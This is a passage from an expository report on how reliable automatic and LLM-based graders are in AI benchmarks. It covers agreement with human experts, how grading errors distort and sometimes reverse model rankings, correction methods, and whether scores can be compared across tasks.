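Averaging also makes the human standard look firmer than it is. On MT-Bench items with the 0–5 scale, the average of the 12 students had a reliability of 0.899, compared with 0.632 for the average of the six models. A larger panel is automatically more reliable, and the usual formula for a single rater's reliability r, given a panel of k raters with reliability R, is

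r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

This gives about 0.43 for one student and 0.22 for one model. The students were still more consistent than the models, but a single student's grades would have been a fairly poor standard. Many benchmarks have only one or two human labels per answer.

### Matching human agreement or recording the spread

Researchers have drawn two conclusions from this disagreement. The first is that an automatic grader is good enough when it disagrees with experts no more than they disagree with each other. Habibullah and colleagues make this comparison in their third-grader test. An automatic grader can also exceed this standard, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than a human grader on the vision exam.

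A benchmark that takes this view needs at least two experts to grade the same sample of answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's. It should use the same measure for agreement between experts and agreement with the model, and compare the model with individual experts as well as with their average. It also has to remove careless mistakes first, because they reduce agreement between experts and so make the test easier for the model to pass. The test was easier to pass on the machine learning exam, where the human graders differed more.

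An automatic grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other may still have room to improve. Suppose two experts each give the correct pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time. If a benchmark's designers stop improving a grader once it agrees with experts 82% of the time, they may accept one that is wrong as often as a single expert.

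The other conclusion is that a benchmark should keep the range of expert verdicts instead of reducing it to one label. Guerdan and colleagues favour this where the criteria allow several interpretations. Experts must be able to mark every verdict they find reasonable, or to choose an option such as "either". The benchmark must then store the share of experts who accept each verdict and state what share an answer needs to pass. In the invented example with 100 answers, it could report that 50% are correct by a strict standard and 80% by a lenient one, without implying that the experts had settled on either.

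This takes more experts than most benchmarks use. If 60% of all qualified experts would pass an answer, a majority of three chosen at random would fail it 35% of the time. Recording every verdict can also make mistakes look like legitimate disagreement. An expert who thinks that `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 3 is wrong, and storing that verdict as a minority opinion would make the benchmark worse.

If running code or checking a source can settle a disagreement, experts should do that and record one answer. The rate at which experts agree with one another is then a useful minimum for an automatic grader. If experts still disagree after checking the facts and agreeing on what the question means, a single label would hide a choice that the benchmark's designers should make openly.

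## Whether model rankings survive a change of grader

A grader can misjudge many answers and still rank the models correctly, as in the earlier example of a harsh grader. The ranking can be wrong when the grader makes more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on some models' answers than on others'.

### How grading errors affect the order

Suppose a grader passes a share s of a model's right answers and fails a share t of its wrong ones. (Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity.) If the model's true accuracy is p, its expected score q is

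q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)

The first term counts right answers that pass, and the second counts false passes. The same equation can be written as

q = (s + t − 1)p + (1 − t)

If s and t are the same for every model, s + t determines whether the expected scores rank the models by accuracy. When the sum is above 1, a more accurate model always has a higher expected score. When it is exactly 1, the grader passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, so every model has the same expected score. When it is below 1, the ranking is reversed.

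Even when a judge's error rates are the same for every model, they distort the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (t = 0.7). It scores models too high if their true accuracy is below 75% and too low if it is above. A true gap of 5 percentage points between two models shrinks to 3, which makes the right order harder to detect but doesn't change it.

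Unequal error rates can change the order:

| Model | True accuracy (p) | Right answers passed (s) | Wrong answers failed (t) | Score (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 95% | 90% | 69.5% |
| B | 65% | 95% | 70% | 72.25% |

The grader passes the same share of both models' right answers, but it passes 30% of B's wrong answers and 10% of A's. These false passes add 10.5 points to B's score and 3 to A's, which puts B ahead even though it is less accurate. With the other figures unchanged, B overtakes A once the grader passes more than about 22% of B's wrong answers. If B's true accuracy were 50%, that threshold would rise to 44%, so a larger gap between the models makes their ranking harder to reverse.

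Small features of an answer can cause differences of this size. In the experiment on code style described earlier, GPT-4o passed more Python programs, both right and wrong, when they contained a comment reading "correct code". At those pass rates, a model with 65% accuracy that always added the comment would score more than 6 points higher than a model with 70% accuracy that never did.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning with the final answer removed and had to decide whether it led to the correct option. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's right answers and only 75% of Gemma's,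 and it was poor at catching wrong answers from either model.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 points, so being from the same family as the judge didn't help. Perhaps Gemma 3 wrote down less of the reasoning behind its correct answers. In that case, the judge may have followed its instructions, but its verdicts were a poor measure of accuracy.

### Correcting the scores

If s and t are known, solving the equation for p recovers the true accuracy:

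p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two statisticians who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula gives (0.695 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.70 for model A and (0.7225 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.65 for model B, so A is ahead again.

To estimate s and t, a researcher has people mark a sample of answers and counts how many of the right ones the grader passed and how many of the wrong ones it failed. It is tempting to do this for one model and reuse the results for the others. But if both models share the same s and t, the corrected gap between them is

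(q_A − q_B) / (s + t − 1)

For any grader that is imperfect but better than chance, the divisor is between 0 and 1, so the correction enlarges the gap but can't change which model is ahead. Using B's error rates for both models would put A at 60.8% and B at 65%, increasing B's false lead from 2.75 points to 4.2.

The same thing happened in Fiedler's biology test. Because the questions had known answers, a third of them could serve as the checked sample. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

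| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| True lead | +4.8 | |

Reusing Qwen's error rates made the error much larger, and the interval still excluded the true value. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. For Gemma 3, s + t − 1 was only 0.09, so the formula multiplied every sampling error by more than ten.

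PPI++, the only method that got the direction right, starts from each model's accuracy on the checked answers, then adjusts it according to how the judge's pass rate differs between the checked answers and the rest. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the checked answers. PPI++ still estimated Gemma 3's lead at three times its true size.

Checking enough answers can take a lot of human work. Suppose people check 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each of models A and B, and the grader marks an unlimited number of others. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula, the margin of error would be about 4 points for A, 6.5 for B and 7.6 for the difference between them, which is too large to establish A's 5-point lead. For B, averaging human verdicts on 200 randomly chosen answers, with no automatic grader, would be about as precise.

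Lee, Zeng and colleagues reduce the amount of checking needed by starting with a small pilot sample, for example ten right and ten wrong answers. They then choose the mix of right and wrong answers to check next based on which of the two error rates adds more to the uncertainty.

No correction can recover information that the grader never produced. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, describes a batch of conversations in which a judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch, the correction formula estimates zero defects or a negative number, whatever error rates the researcher enters.

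### Rankings that changed

The largest change in rankings came from replacing one fixed check with another. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, included 1,324 difficult mathematics problems. Each prompt included five worked examples, and models had to end their answers with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program extracted the answer, converted it to a mathematical expression and compared it with the stored answer.

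Each of these steps could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The program found no answer in "So it's 1/9" because the sentence wasn't in the expected wording. It couldn't read some intervals and matrices, and it treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face replaced the program with a more flexible one, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

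Scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, but unevenly. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because they usually put their answers in boxed notation, which the old program couldn't extract. If the new verdicts are right and the old program rarely passed a wrong answer, then it had accepted fewer than half of the Qwen models' right answers and little more than a third of DeepSeek's.

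The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, with Nvidia's AceMath models moving to the top. On the overall leaderboard, which also covers other tasks, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more. The leaderboard has 3,751 models, so 200 places is only about 5% of the list, and a small change in score can move a model past many others.

Hugging Face presented the scores as a measure of mathematical ability, and for that purpose the score differences caused by answer format were errors. The old ranking might still be useful to a developer whose software needs answers in an exact format, because models that failed to follow one scored lower.

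Chandak and colleagues found smaller but statistically significant changes in the rankings when they moved 17 models from multiple choice to answer matching. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout in the GPQA-Diamond rankings. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku climbed, possibly because their developers had trained them mainly for conversation. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best scored about 60%.

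The task became harder when the grader changed, because the models answered again without seeing the options. Some may have been relatively good at recognising a correct option and relatively bad at producing an answer, in which case both rankings could be accurate. The result is good evidence that the test format affects which model looks best, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from grading errors.

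*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) ranks judges, not the models they grade. It compares judges' verdicts with human labels on four datasets. No judge was best on all four. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, and mimo-v2-pro led on a sample from Chatbot Arena.

Newer or larger judges were not reliably better. Yang and colleagues tested six upgrades, each to the next size of Qwen3 or the next release of MiniMax's M2 series, and made 18 comparisons between old and new judges across the datasets. Only two showed a significant improvement, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. These results suggest that replacing a grader will change the error rates, but they don't show that it would change the ranking of the graded models.

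More direct evidence comes from Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, though they ranked research proposals instead of models. They took proposals based on machine learning papers and had an old and a new version of the same judge score them without a reference answer. They then compared which proposals each version put in its top 30%:

| Upgrade | Kendall's tau between old and new order | Share of the top 30% that changed |
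|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.18 | 59% |

Part of this turnover is random, because a judge's scores vary between runs. Zhang and Yang found that the upgrades caused 12, 35 and 14 percentage points more turnover than rerunning the same judge.

The three upgrades went wrong in different ways. Qwen's new version was mostly just more lenient than the old one. Gemma's was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral's gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each and could list their defects.

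Adjusting for a grader's strictness can reduce disagreement about which answers pass a cut-off. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with the stricter GPT-5.5, the two graders put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of a cut-off. Recalibrating the scores reduced this to 19%. But an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores can't restore a ranking that has changed.

Model rankings should be steadier than these proposal rankings. Each proposal was ranked by a single score, but a model's benchmark result averages hundreds of verdicts, so grading errors unrelated to the model mostly cancel out.

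### Rankings that held

Chandak and colleagues also compared three language models as answer matchers: DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Scout and the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Their rankings differed, but none of the differences was statistically significant. DeepSeek and Llama agreed most closely. The researchers saw no sign that a matcher favoured models from its own family. However, GPQA-Diamond is small, so only fairly large differences there would be significant.

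An October 2026 test found even less change. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, compared systems that search through documents to answer difficult questions. They first graded the answers with GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model, and then regraded five systems' answers with GPT-5.6 Terra, a more capable one. Each grader judged every answer three times and the majority decided. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 150:

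| System | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| PANINI-DR | 110 | 111 |
| SLEUTH | 86 | 86 |
| HyMem | 73 | 73 |
| Omni-Decision | 71 | 71 |
| Re-TRAC | 59 | 59 |

Only one of the 750 verdicts changed, but the conditions strongly favoured agreement. The questions asked for a specific person or thing, and both graders came from OpenAI and used the same instructions. All five systems also ran on the same language model, gpt-oss-120b, so their answers were probably similar in style. That would make a grader unlikely to mark one system's mistakes more leniently than another's.

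Changing the standard for credit affected the results more than changing the grader did. When Turali and colleagues gave credit only for correct answers that could be recovered from the evidence each system had saved, PANINI-DR's advantage grew.

### Why some rankings held and others didn't

The examples differ in several ways at once:

| Change | Did the models' task change? | Effect on the order |
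|---|---|---|
| Old mathematics program to Math-Verify | No | Large, except in the overall top four |
| Multiple choice to answer matching | Yes, the options were gone | Some significant changes |
| One answer matcher to another | No | Small and not significant |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Terra | No | None |
| Old judge to new, no reference answer | No, but these were proposals | Large |

The kind of grader probably matters most. The rankings held when both graders were capable language models given the same reference answers and instructions. Such graders seldom disagree, which limits how much the ranking can change. If two graders disagree on a share d of each model's answers, neither model's score can change by more than d, so the gap between two models can't change by more than 2d. Switching between graders that agree on 97% of answers can therefore reverse the order of two models only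 if they are within 6 points of each other. At 75% agreement, the limit is 50 points, which rules out few reversals.

This limit describes the worst case, in which every disagreement raises one model's score and lowers the other's. Disagreements spread evenly across both models affect the ranking much less. Someone choosing a grader would therefore benefit from knowing the agreement rate for each model as well as the overall rate.

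The gap between models also affects whether their order changes, as the example of A and B showed, but it can't fully explain the results. HyMem and Omni-Decision kept their order even though they were only two answers apart, because the graders agreed on all of their answers. In the biology test, Gemma 3 lost its lead even though it was truly ahead by almost 5 points.

The effect of question type is harder to separate from that of the other factors. Short factual questions produced the most stable rankings, but Hugging Face's problems also had short, definite answers, and their ranking changed the most. Having a single correct answer evidently doesn't keep a ranking stable if the grader recognises that answer in only one format. None of the stable rankings came from questions that called for long explanations or advice. The evidence described earlier is less reassuring for such questions,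 since adjusting for length moved a medical model from first to last of three on the hard version of HealthBench.

Model rankings on code benchmarks can also change, even when graders run the code. When researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the leading system fell to fifth place. The pairwise study of June 2026 found that, without a reference answer, some weak judges ranked models well on SimpleQA and others barely beat chance.

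A ranking that survives a change of grader may still be wrong if both graders make the same mistakes, as language models often do. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B judge the same pairs several times and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the errors were almost perfectly correlated. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. Regrading with a second language model is therefore a weaker test than regrading with people or with a program that can check the answers.

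### Confident rankings from noisy verdicts

A large benchmark can make a biased ranking look certain. If models A and B from the first example each answered 10,000 questions, B would score 2.75 points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 4. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for the grader's greater leniency towards B, so the whole interval favours B even though A is better.

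*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar can happen on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena users. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. In the paper's version, the judge rates five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and then gives an overall verdict.

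If the judge really based its verdict on the criteria, the five ratings should largely predict it. The researchers fitted formulas that predicted the overall verdict from the ratings, including some in which the criteria could interact. This is the share of the variation in verdicts that the ratings left unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
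| QwQ-32B | 52% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% to 90% |

The higher figures for the last two judges come from runs without step-by-step reasoning. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so a model that ranked high for style nearly always ranked high for correctness too.

None of this is visible in the final ranking. Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, and fits a Bradley-Terry model. After that step, R² was about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the method produces high-confidence rankings that are largely noise.

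"Noise" may be too strong a word for verdicts that the five ratings don't explain, since the judge may be responding consistently to something outside the list, such as how well an answer fits the particular request. The high correlations between criteria could also be partly real, because a model that gives more correct answers may well give more complete ones. Averaging over 500 requests is supposed to remove random variation, so a smooth ranking isn't suspicious in itself, even if the individual verdicts are noisy. The near-perfect fit may partly reflect the small number of data points, because each model has only one averaged score and a formula with five adjustable weights can fit a few points closely.

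The study by Feuer and colleagues shows that a stable ranking is poor evidence that the judge applied the stated criteria. When they had the judge rate each criterion separately instead of all at once, the scores changed greatly but the order of the models stayed the same. The order may be a reliable record of the judge's preferences, but the reasons for them remain mostly unknown.

### Ranking models without knowing the error rates

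Most benchmark users don't know s and t and lack the resources to estimate them for every model. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores still rank the models correctly, given enough questions, if the grader gives only a pass or a fail, has the same error rates for every model, and is better than chance. Each model's accuracy remains unknown, because many combinations of p, s and t produce the same score.

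With three or more possible marks, even the order can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge gives 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly right answer and 2 for a right answer, and marks 100 answers from each of two models:

| Model | Marked 0 | Marked 1 | Marked 2 | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 | 10 | 45 | 1.00 |
| Y | 18 | 64 | 18 | 1.00 |

If the judge's only fault is that it marks one right answer in ten as partly right, the true averages are 1.05 for X and 1.02 for Y. If its only fault is that it marks one wrong answer in ten as partly right, they are 0.95 and 0.98. The marks are the same in both cases, and the judge treats the two models identically, but X is better in the first case and Y in the second. Collecting more answers with the same proportions of marks wouldn't show which model is better.

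Vossler and colleagues therefore use Bayesian inference. The researcher states which error rates are plausible for the judge and how much they might vary from model to model. The method combines these assumptions with the judge's marks to calculate the probability of each ranking. It excludes the marks that a judge gives to its own model family. The researcher can repeat the analysis with different assumptions to see whether the ranking depends on them.

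The test covered 19 models, graded by two fairly weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The table compares the Bayesian method with two simpler ones, averaging and the bootstrap. Both treat the judges' marks as correct, but the bootstrap also repeatedly resamples the questions to estimate how much the ranking depends on which ones were chosen. "Coverage" is how often a 95% interval for a model's rank contained its true rank, so it should be about 95%.

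| Benchmark | Spearman's rho, averaging | Spearman's rho, Bayesian | Coverage, bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.720 | 0.818 | 72% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.834 | 0.822 | 90% | 93% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.758 | 0.773 | 54% | 56% |

The Bayesian method improved the ranking substantially only on GPQA, where the questions were hardest for the judges. On MMLU-Pro, it did slightly worse than averaging. Its intervals reflected the uncertainty better on all three benchmarks, but they were still much too narrow on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems marked on a three-point scale. Coverage there rose to 72% when Vossler and colleagues assumed that the judges' errors varied moderately between models, and to 90% when they allowed much more variation. The "true" ranks on Omni-MATH may also contain errors, because they came from a language model, although it had a reference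 solution.

The method would still rank model B above model A if the researcher assumed that the grader's error rate was the same for both. Allowing the rates to differ would widen the interval for each model's rank until neither model was clearly ahead. Without a sample of checked answers from each model, this uncertain ranking is the most accurate result the researcher can report.

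## Whether scores can be compared across tasks

Scores of 76% on writing code and 58% on explaining it show that a model writes code better than it explains it only if scores are consistent across tasks. "Consistent" can mean three things. With equal accuracy, the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on every task. With a common scale, a given score stands for the same level of performance on every task. With a stable order, the models that do best on one task also do best on the others.

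A benchmark can have an accurate grader, a stable ranking of models across tasks, or a common scale for scores without having the other two. If a grader halves every model's score on one task, the ranking stays the same, but scores on that task can't be compared directly with scores on other tasks. Even with a perfectly accurate grader, the ranking may change between tasks, because some models really are good at writing code and bad at explaining it.

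### Judges are more accurate on some tasks than on others

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, compared automatic graders with people on three programming tasks: translating code into another language, writing a function from a description, and summarising what a piece of code does. Each task had 150 answers from a pool of 12 models. Two people scored every answer from 1 to 5 with the reference answer in view, and the researchers averaged their scores. The language model judges didn't see the reference answer.

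The table gives each grader's correlation with the human average, where 1 is a perfect match. The last row gives the correlation between the two people's scores.

| Grader | Translation | Writing code | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one score | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, answers in batches, five rounds | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 scores | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, one score | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
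| Best word-overlap score | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| One person with the other | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other on translation, but were nearly useless on summaries. People also agreed less about summaries, but that explains little of the drop. If the two people's errors were independent, a perfect judge would correlate with their average at about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.96 on translation. Wang and colleagues suggest that many models explained the code step by step instead of summarising it, and that the judges did not detect this. Clearer instructions might therefore fix part of the problem.

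Judges don't always struggle with summaries. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that GPT-4 Turbo did better on summaries than on code. It agreed moderately with people about the quality of 1,163 summaries, but when it judged 2,686 Java and Python functions, it passed half of the wrong ones. A function counted as wrong if it failed its tests. Crupi and colleagues removed 27 problems whose tests accepted a function that did nothing, but narrow tests may still have rejected some correct code. The results for code and summaries also aren't directly comparable, because one is an error rate measured against tests and the other is agreement with human ratings.

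The best judge on one benchmark may be among the worst on another. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, which consists of pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These are four of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
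| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Norman and colleagues say in their abstract that the largest move was 14 places, but Llama's kappas put it 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Some of this drop means little, because the kappas of all 21 judges were within 0.135 of each other on MT-Bench. A kappa just over 0.03 lower would have put Llama about 15th there. But its kappa of 0.283 on JudgeBench was far below the leaders', so the close scores on MT-Bench can't explain the whole drop. Llama was evidently much better at predicting people's preferences on MT-Bench than correctness on JudgeBench.

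Small judges can have opposite strengths. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that LLaMA-3-8B's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.462 on instruction following and 0.026 on mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B's correlated at 0.154 and 0.506. A researcher who tested the two judges only on mathematics would choose the worse one for instruction following.

Grading accuracy also depends on the kind of answer within a single subject. In Chandak and colleagues' test, language models matched short answers to competition mathematics problems almost perfectly, but proofs are much harder to grade. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that treats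 a two-point disagreement as four times as serious as a one-point one.

Agreement between two experts was 0.76. None of the 14 models reached 0.70 agreement with the experts' grades, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached only 0.53 when it had neither. The sample was small, and mistakes that people plant may be harder or easier to find than those that models make. Still, a judge that matches final answers well can't necessarily follow a long argument.

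*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of language model judges in software engineering. Of these, 27 covered generated code and only two covered answers to software questions. A designer who wants to grade explanations can't safely assume that a judge will be as accurate on them as it was on code.

### The same percentage can mean different things

InfiBench shows how hard it is to compare scores from different graders. GPT-4 scored 76.00% on questions graded with unit tests, 66.61% on those graded with keywords and 58.08% on fill-in-the-blank questions. Li and colleagues take these scores as a sign that GPT-4 may lack the general ability to answer varied coding questions, especially when it has to follow a template.

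But the scores could also arise if GPT-4 were equally good at all three kinds of question and the checks differed only in strictness. Suppose GPT-4 answered 80% of the questions in each group correctly, and each check passed 10% of its wrong answers. By the formula used earlier, q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p), the three scores would result if the unit tests passed 92.5% of the right answers, the keyword rules 81% and the blank-filling checks 70%. It's also possible that the checks were equally strict and GPT-4's ability varied, or that one group simply had harder questions. Each group provides one score, but there are at least three unknowns (p, s and t), so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

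Comparing GPT-4 with people doesn't show how strict the checks are. GPT-4 did better on unit tests than on keywords, but the human answers described earlier did far worse on unit tests, probably because the people who wrote them had never seen the tests' format requirements. The same check can therefore be easy for one group of answers to pass and almost impossible for another.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark collects answers. When Li and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its output more varied, from 0.2 to 1.0, its overall score for the best of ten answers rose from 70.64% to 76.15%. The model was unchanged, but greater variety made it more likely that at least one of the ten answers would pass the grading program.

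Converting scores to the same range doesn't ensure that they can be compared across tasks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) converts differences on a 1–10 scale to a 0–5 scale by multiplying them by 5/9, so a gain of 0.2 becomes 0.11. This makes the units the same size, but a judge may still apply a stricter standard for a middling score on one task than on another. The paper doesn't convert win rates from pairwise comparisons, because they measure something different from a score.

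### When models change places between tasks

The evidence on whether models rank in the same order across tasks seems contradictory. Shah and colleagues divided StackEval's questions into four types: debugging, implementation, optimisation and concepts. Models' scores on any two types correlated at 0.91 to 1.00, so a model that was good at debugging was nearly always good at explaining concepts. Correlations between coding benchmarks were lower, from 0.72 to 0.92.

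Three versions of Code Llama 34B, a 2023 coding model from Meta, show a much sharper contrast. One is the base model, one had extra training on Python code, and one had training in following instructions. Li and colleagues report these scores:

| Version | HumanEval | InfiBench |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 53.7% | 43.13% |
| Base | 48.8% | 47.36% |
| Instruct | 41.5% | 50.45% |

The two benchmarks rank the three versions in opposite orders. After Python training, the model solved 8 more of HumanEval's 164 problems but scored about 10 points lower on InfiBench, out of 234. The other three sizes of Code Llama showed the same pattern, although two of the InfiBench losses were under half a point.

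The extra training may have narrowed the model's abilities, since HumanEval is entirely in Python and only 47 of InfiBench's questions are. But HumanEval grades every answer by running tests, whereas InfiBench mostly looks for keywords. If Python training taught the model to reply with code and little explanation, the model could have lost points on InfiBench for missing keywords even where its solutions worked. The benchmarks differ in both task and grader, so we can't tell from the reversal how much each contributed.

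StackEval used one grader for every question type, which creates the opposite risk. Suppose that models' true abilities on two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. A judge also raises or lowers each model's score by a fixed amount because of its writing style. Let these style adjustments vary between models as much as ability does, with no relation between the two. If the same judge grades both tasks, each model gets the same adjustment twice, and the correlation between scores is

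(0.5 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.75

If each task has its own grader, with unrelated preferences, the correlation is

0.5 / (1 + 1) = 0.25

The models are the same in both cases, but they look more consistent than they are with a shared grader and less consistent than they are with separate graders.

StackEval's correlations may be mostly due to factors other than the judge. Its models ranged from weak to very strong, which raises correlations by itself, and all the questions came from related question-and-answer sites. Remeli and Hardt found that allowing for style barely changed their rankings, so the judge may inflate the correlations only slightly. StackEval's figures alone can't show by how much, because every score depends on the same judge.

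### One grader for everything or one for each task

The main argument for a single grader is that it removes one difference between tasks. A developer can read StackEval's results as the share of answers that would let someone stop searching, whether the question was about a bug or a concept. The results could not be read this way if answers about bugs were graded with tests and answers about concepts with keywords. A single set of instructions is also easier to publish, check and keep unchanged for years.

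The same grader may apply different standards to different tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate was 88.0% on StackEval but 61.3% on the newer questions in StackUnseen. Shah and colleagues attribute such drops to models' difficulty with recent technology. That is plausible, but a judge may also know less about recent software and reject more correct answers about it.

Accuracy is the best argument for choosing a separate grader for each task. In Wang and colleagues' results, the best single grader's correlation with human judgments averaged 0.56 across the three tasks. Using the best grader for each task, including word overlap for summaries, raises the average to 0.66. Some of that gain is luck, because the graders were chosen and evaluated on the same data. Even so, a judge with a correlation of 0.2 is a poor choice for grading summaries.

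Adapting the instructions to the benchmark can also help a judge tell models apart. Anand graded the same MT-Bench answers with a general 0–5 rubric and with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Differences between models accounted for 4.8% of the variation in scores with the general rubric and 8.4% with MT-Bench's instructions. Ranking models reliably from 30 questions required 18 judges with the general rubric and 3 with MT-Bench's instructions.

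Benchmark designers can use a different grader for each task and still aim for one standard. They would first define a passing answer the same way for every task, for example as one that lets a developer proceed without more help. People would then apply that definition to a sample of answers from each task, and the designers would use their judgments to correct each grader's scores. Without these human judgments, the scores can be used to compare models within a task but not to compare results between tasks.

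### Separating the model, the task and the grader

To find out why scores differ, a researcher can collect every model's answers on every task and have several graders mark all of them. Each average score then has eight parts:

score = overall average + model + task + grader + model × task + model × grader + task × grader + remainder

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. Model × task is large if models are good at different things. Model × grader is large if a grader favours some models on every task, which makes the models' ranking look stable across tasks. Task × grader is large if a grader is unusually harsh on some tasks, so its scores on different tasks are not on a common scale. The remainder includes random error and any preference a grader has for a model on only one task.

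In this invented example, a reference-free judge and a rubric both grade two models on two tasks:

| | Judge: fix a bug | Judge: explain an error | Rubric: fix a bug | Rubric: explain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75 | 65 | 65 | 43 |
| Model B | 59 | 57 | 61 | 55 |

The overall average is 60. Model A averages 62, so its model effect is +2 and B's is −2. The average for fixing bugs is 65 (an effect of +5), and the judge's average is 64 (+4). From these effects, A should average 60 + 2 + 4 = 66 with the judge. It actually averages 70, so the model × grader effect is +4. The other interactions work the same way. With two models, two tasks and two graders, each effect has the same size in every cell, and its square is its contribution to the variance:

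| Source | Size of effect | Square | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| Task | 5 | 25 | 33% |
| Grader | 4 | 16 | 21% |
| Model × task | 3 | 9 | 12% |
| Model × grader | 4 | 16 | 21% |
| Task × grader | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| Remainder | 1 | 1 | 1% |

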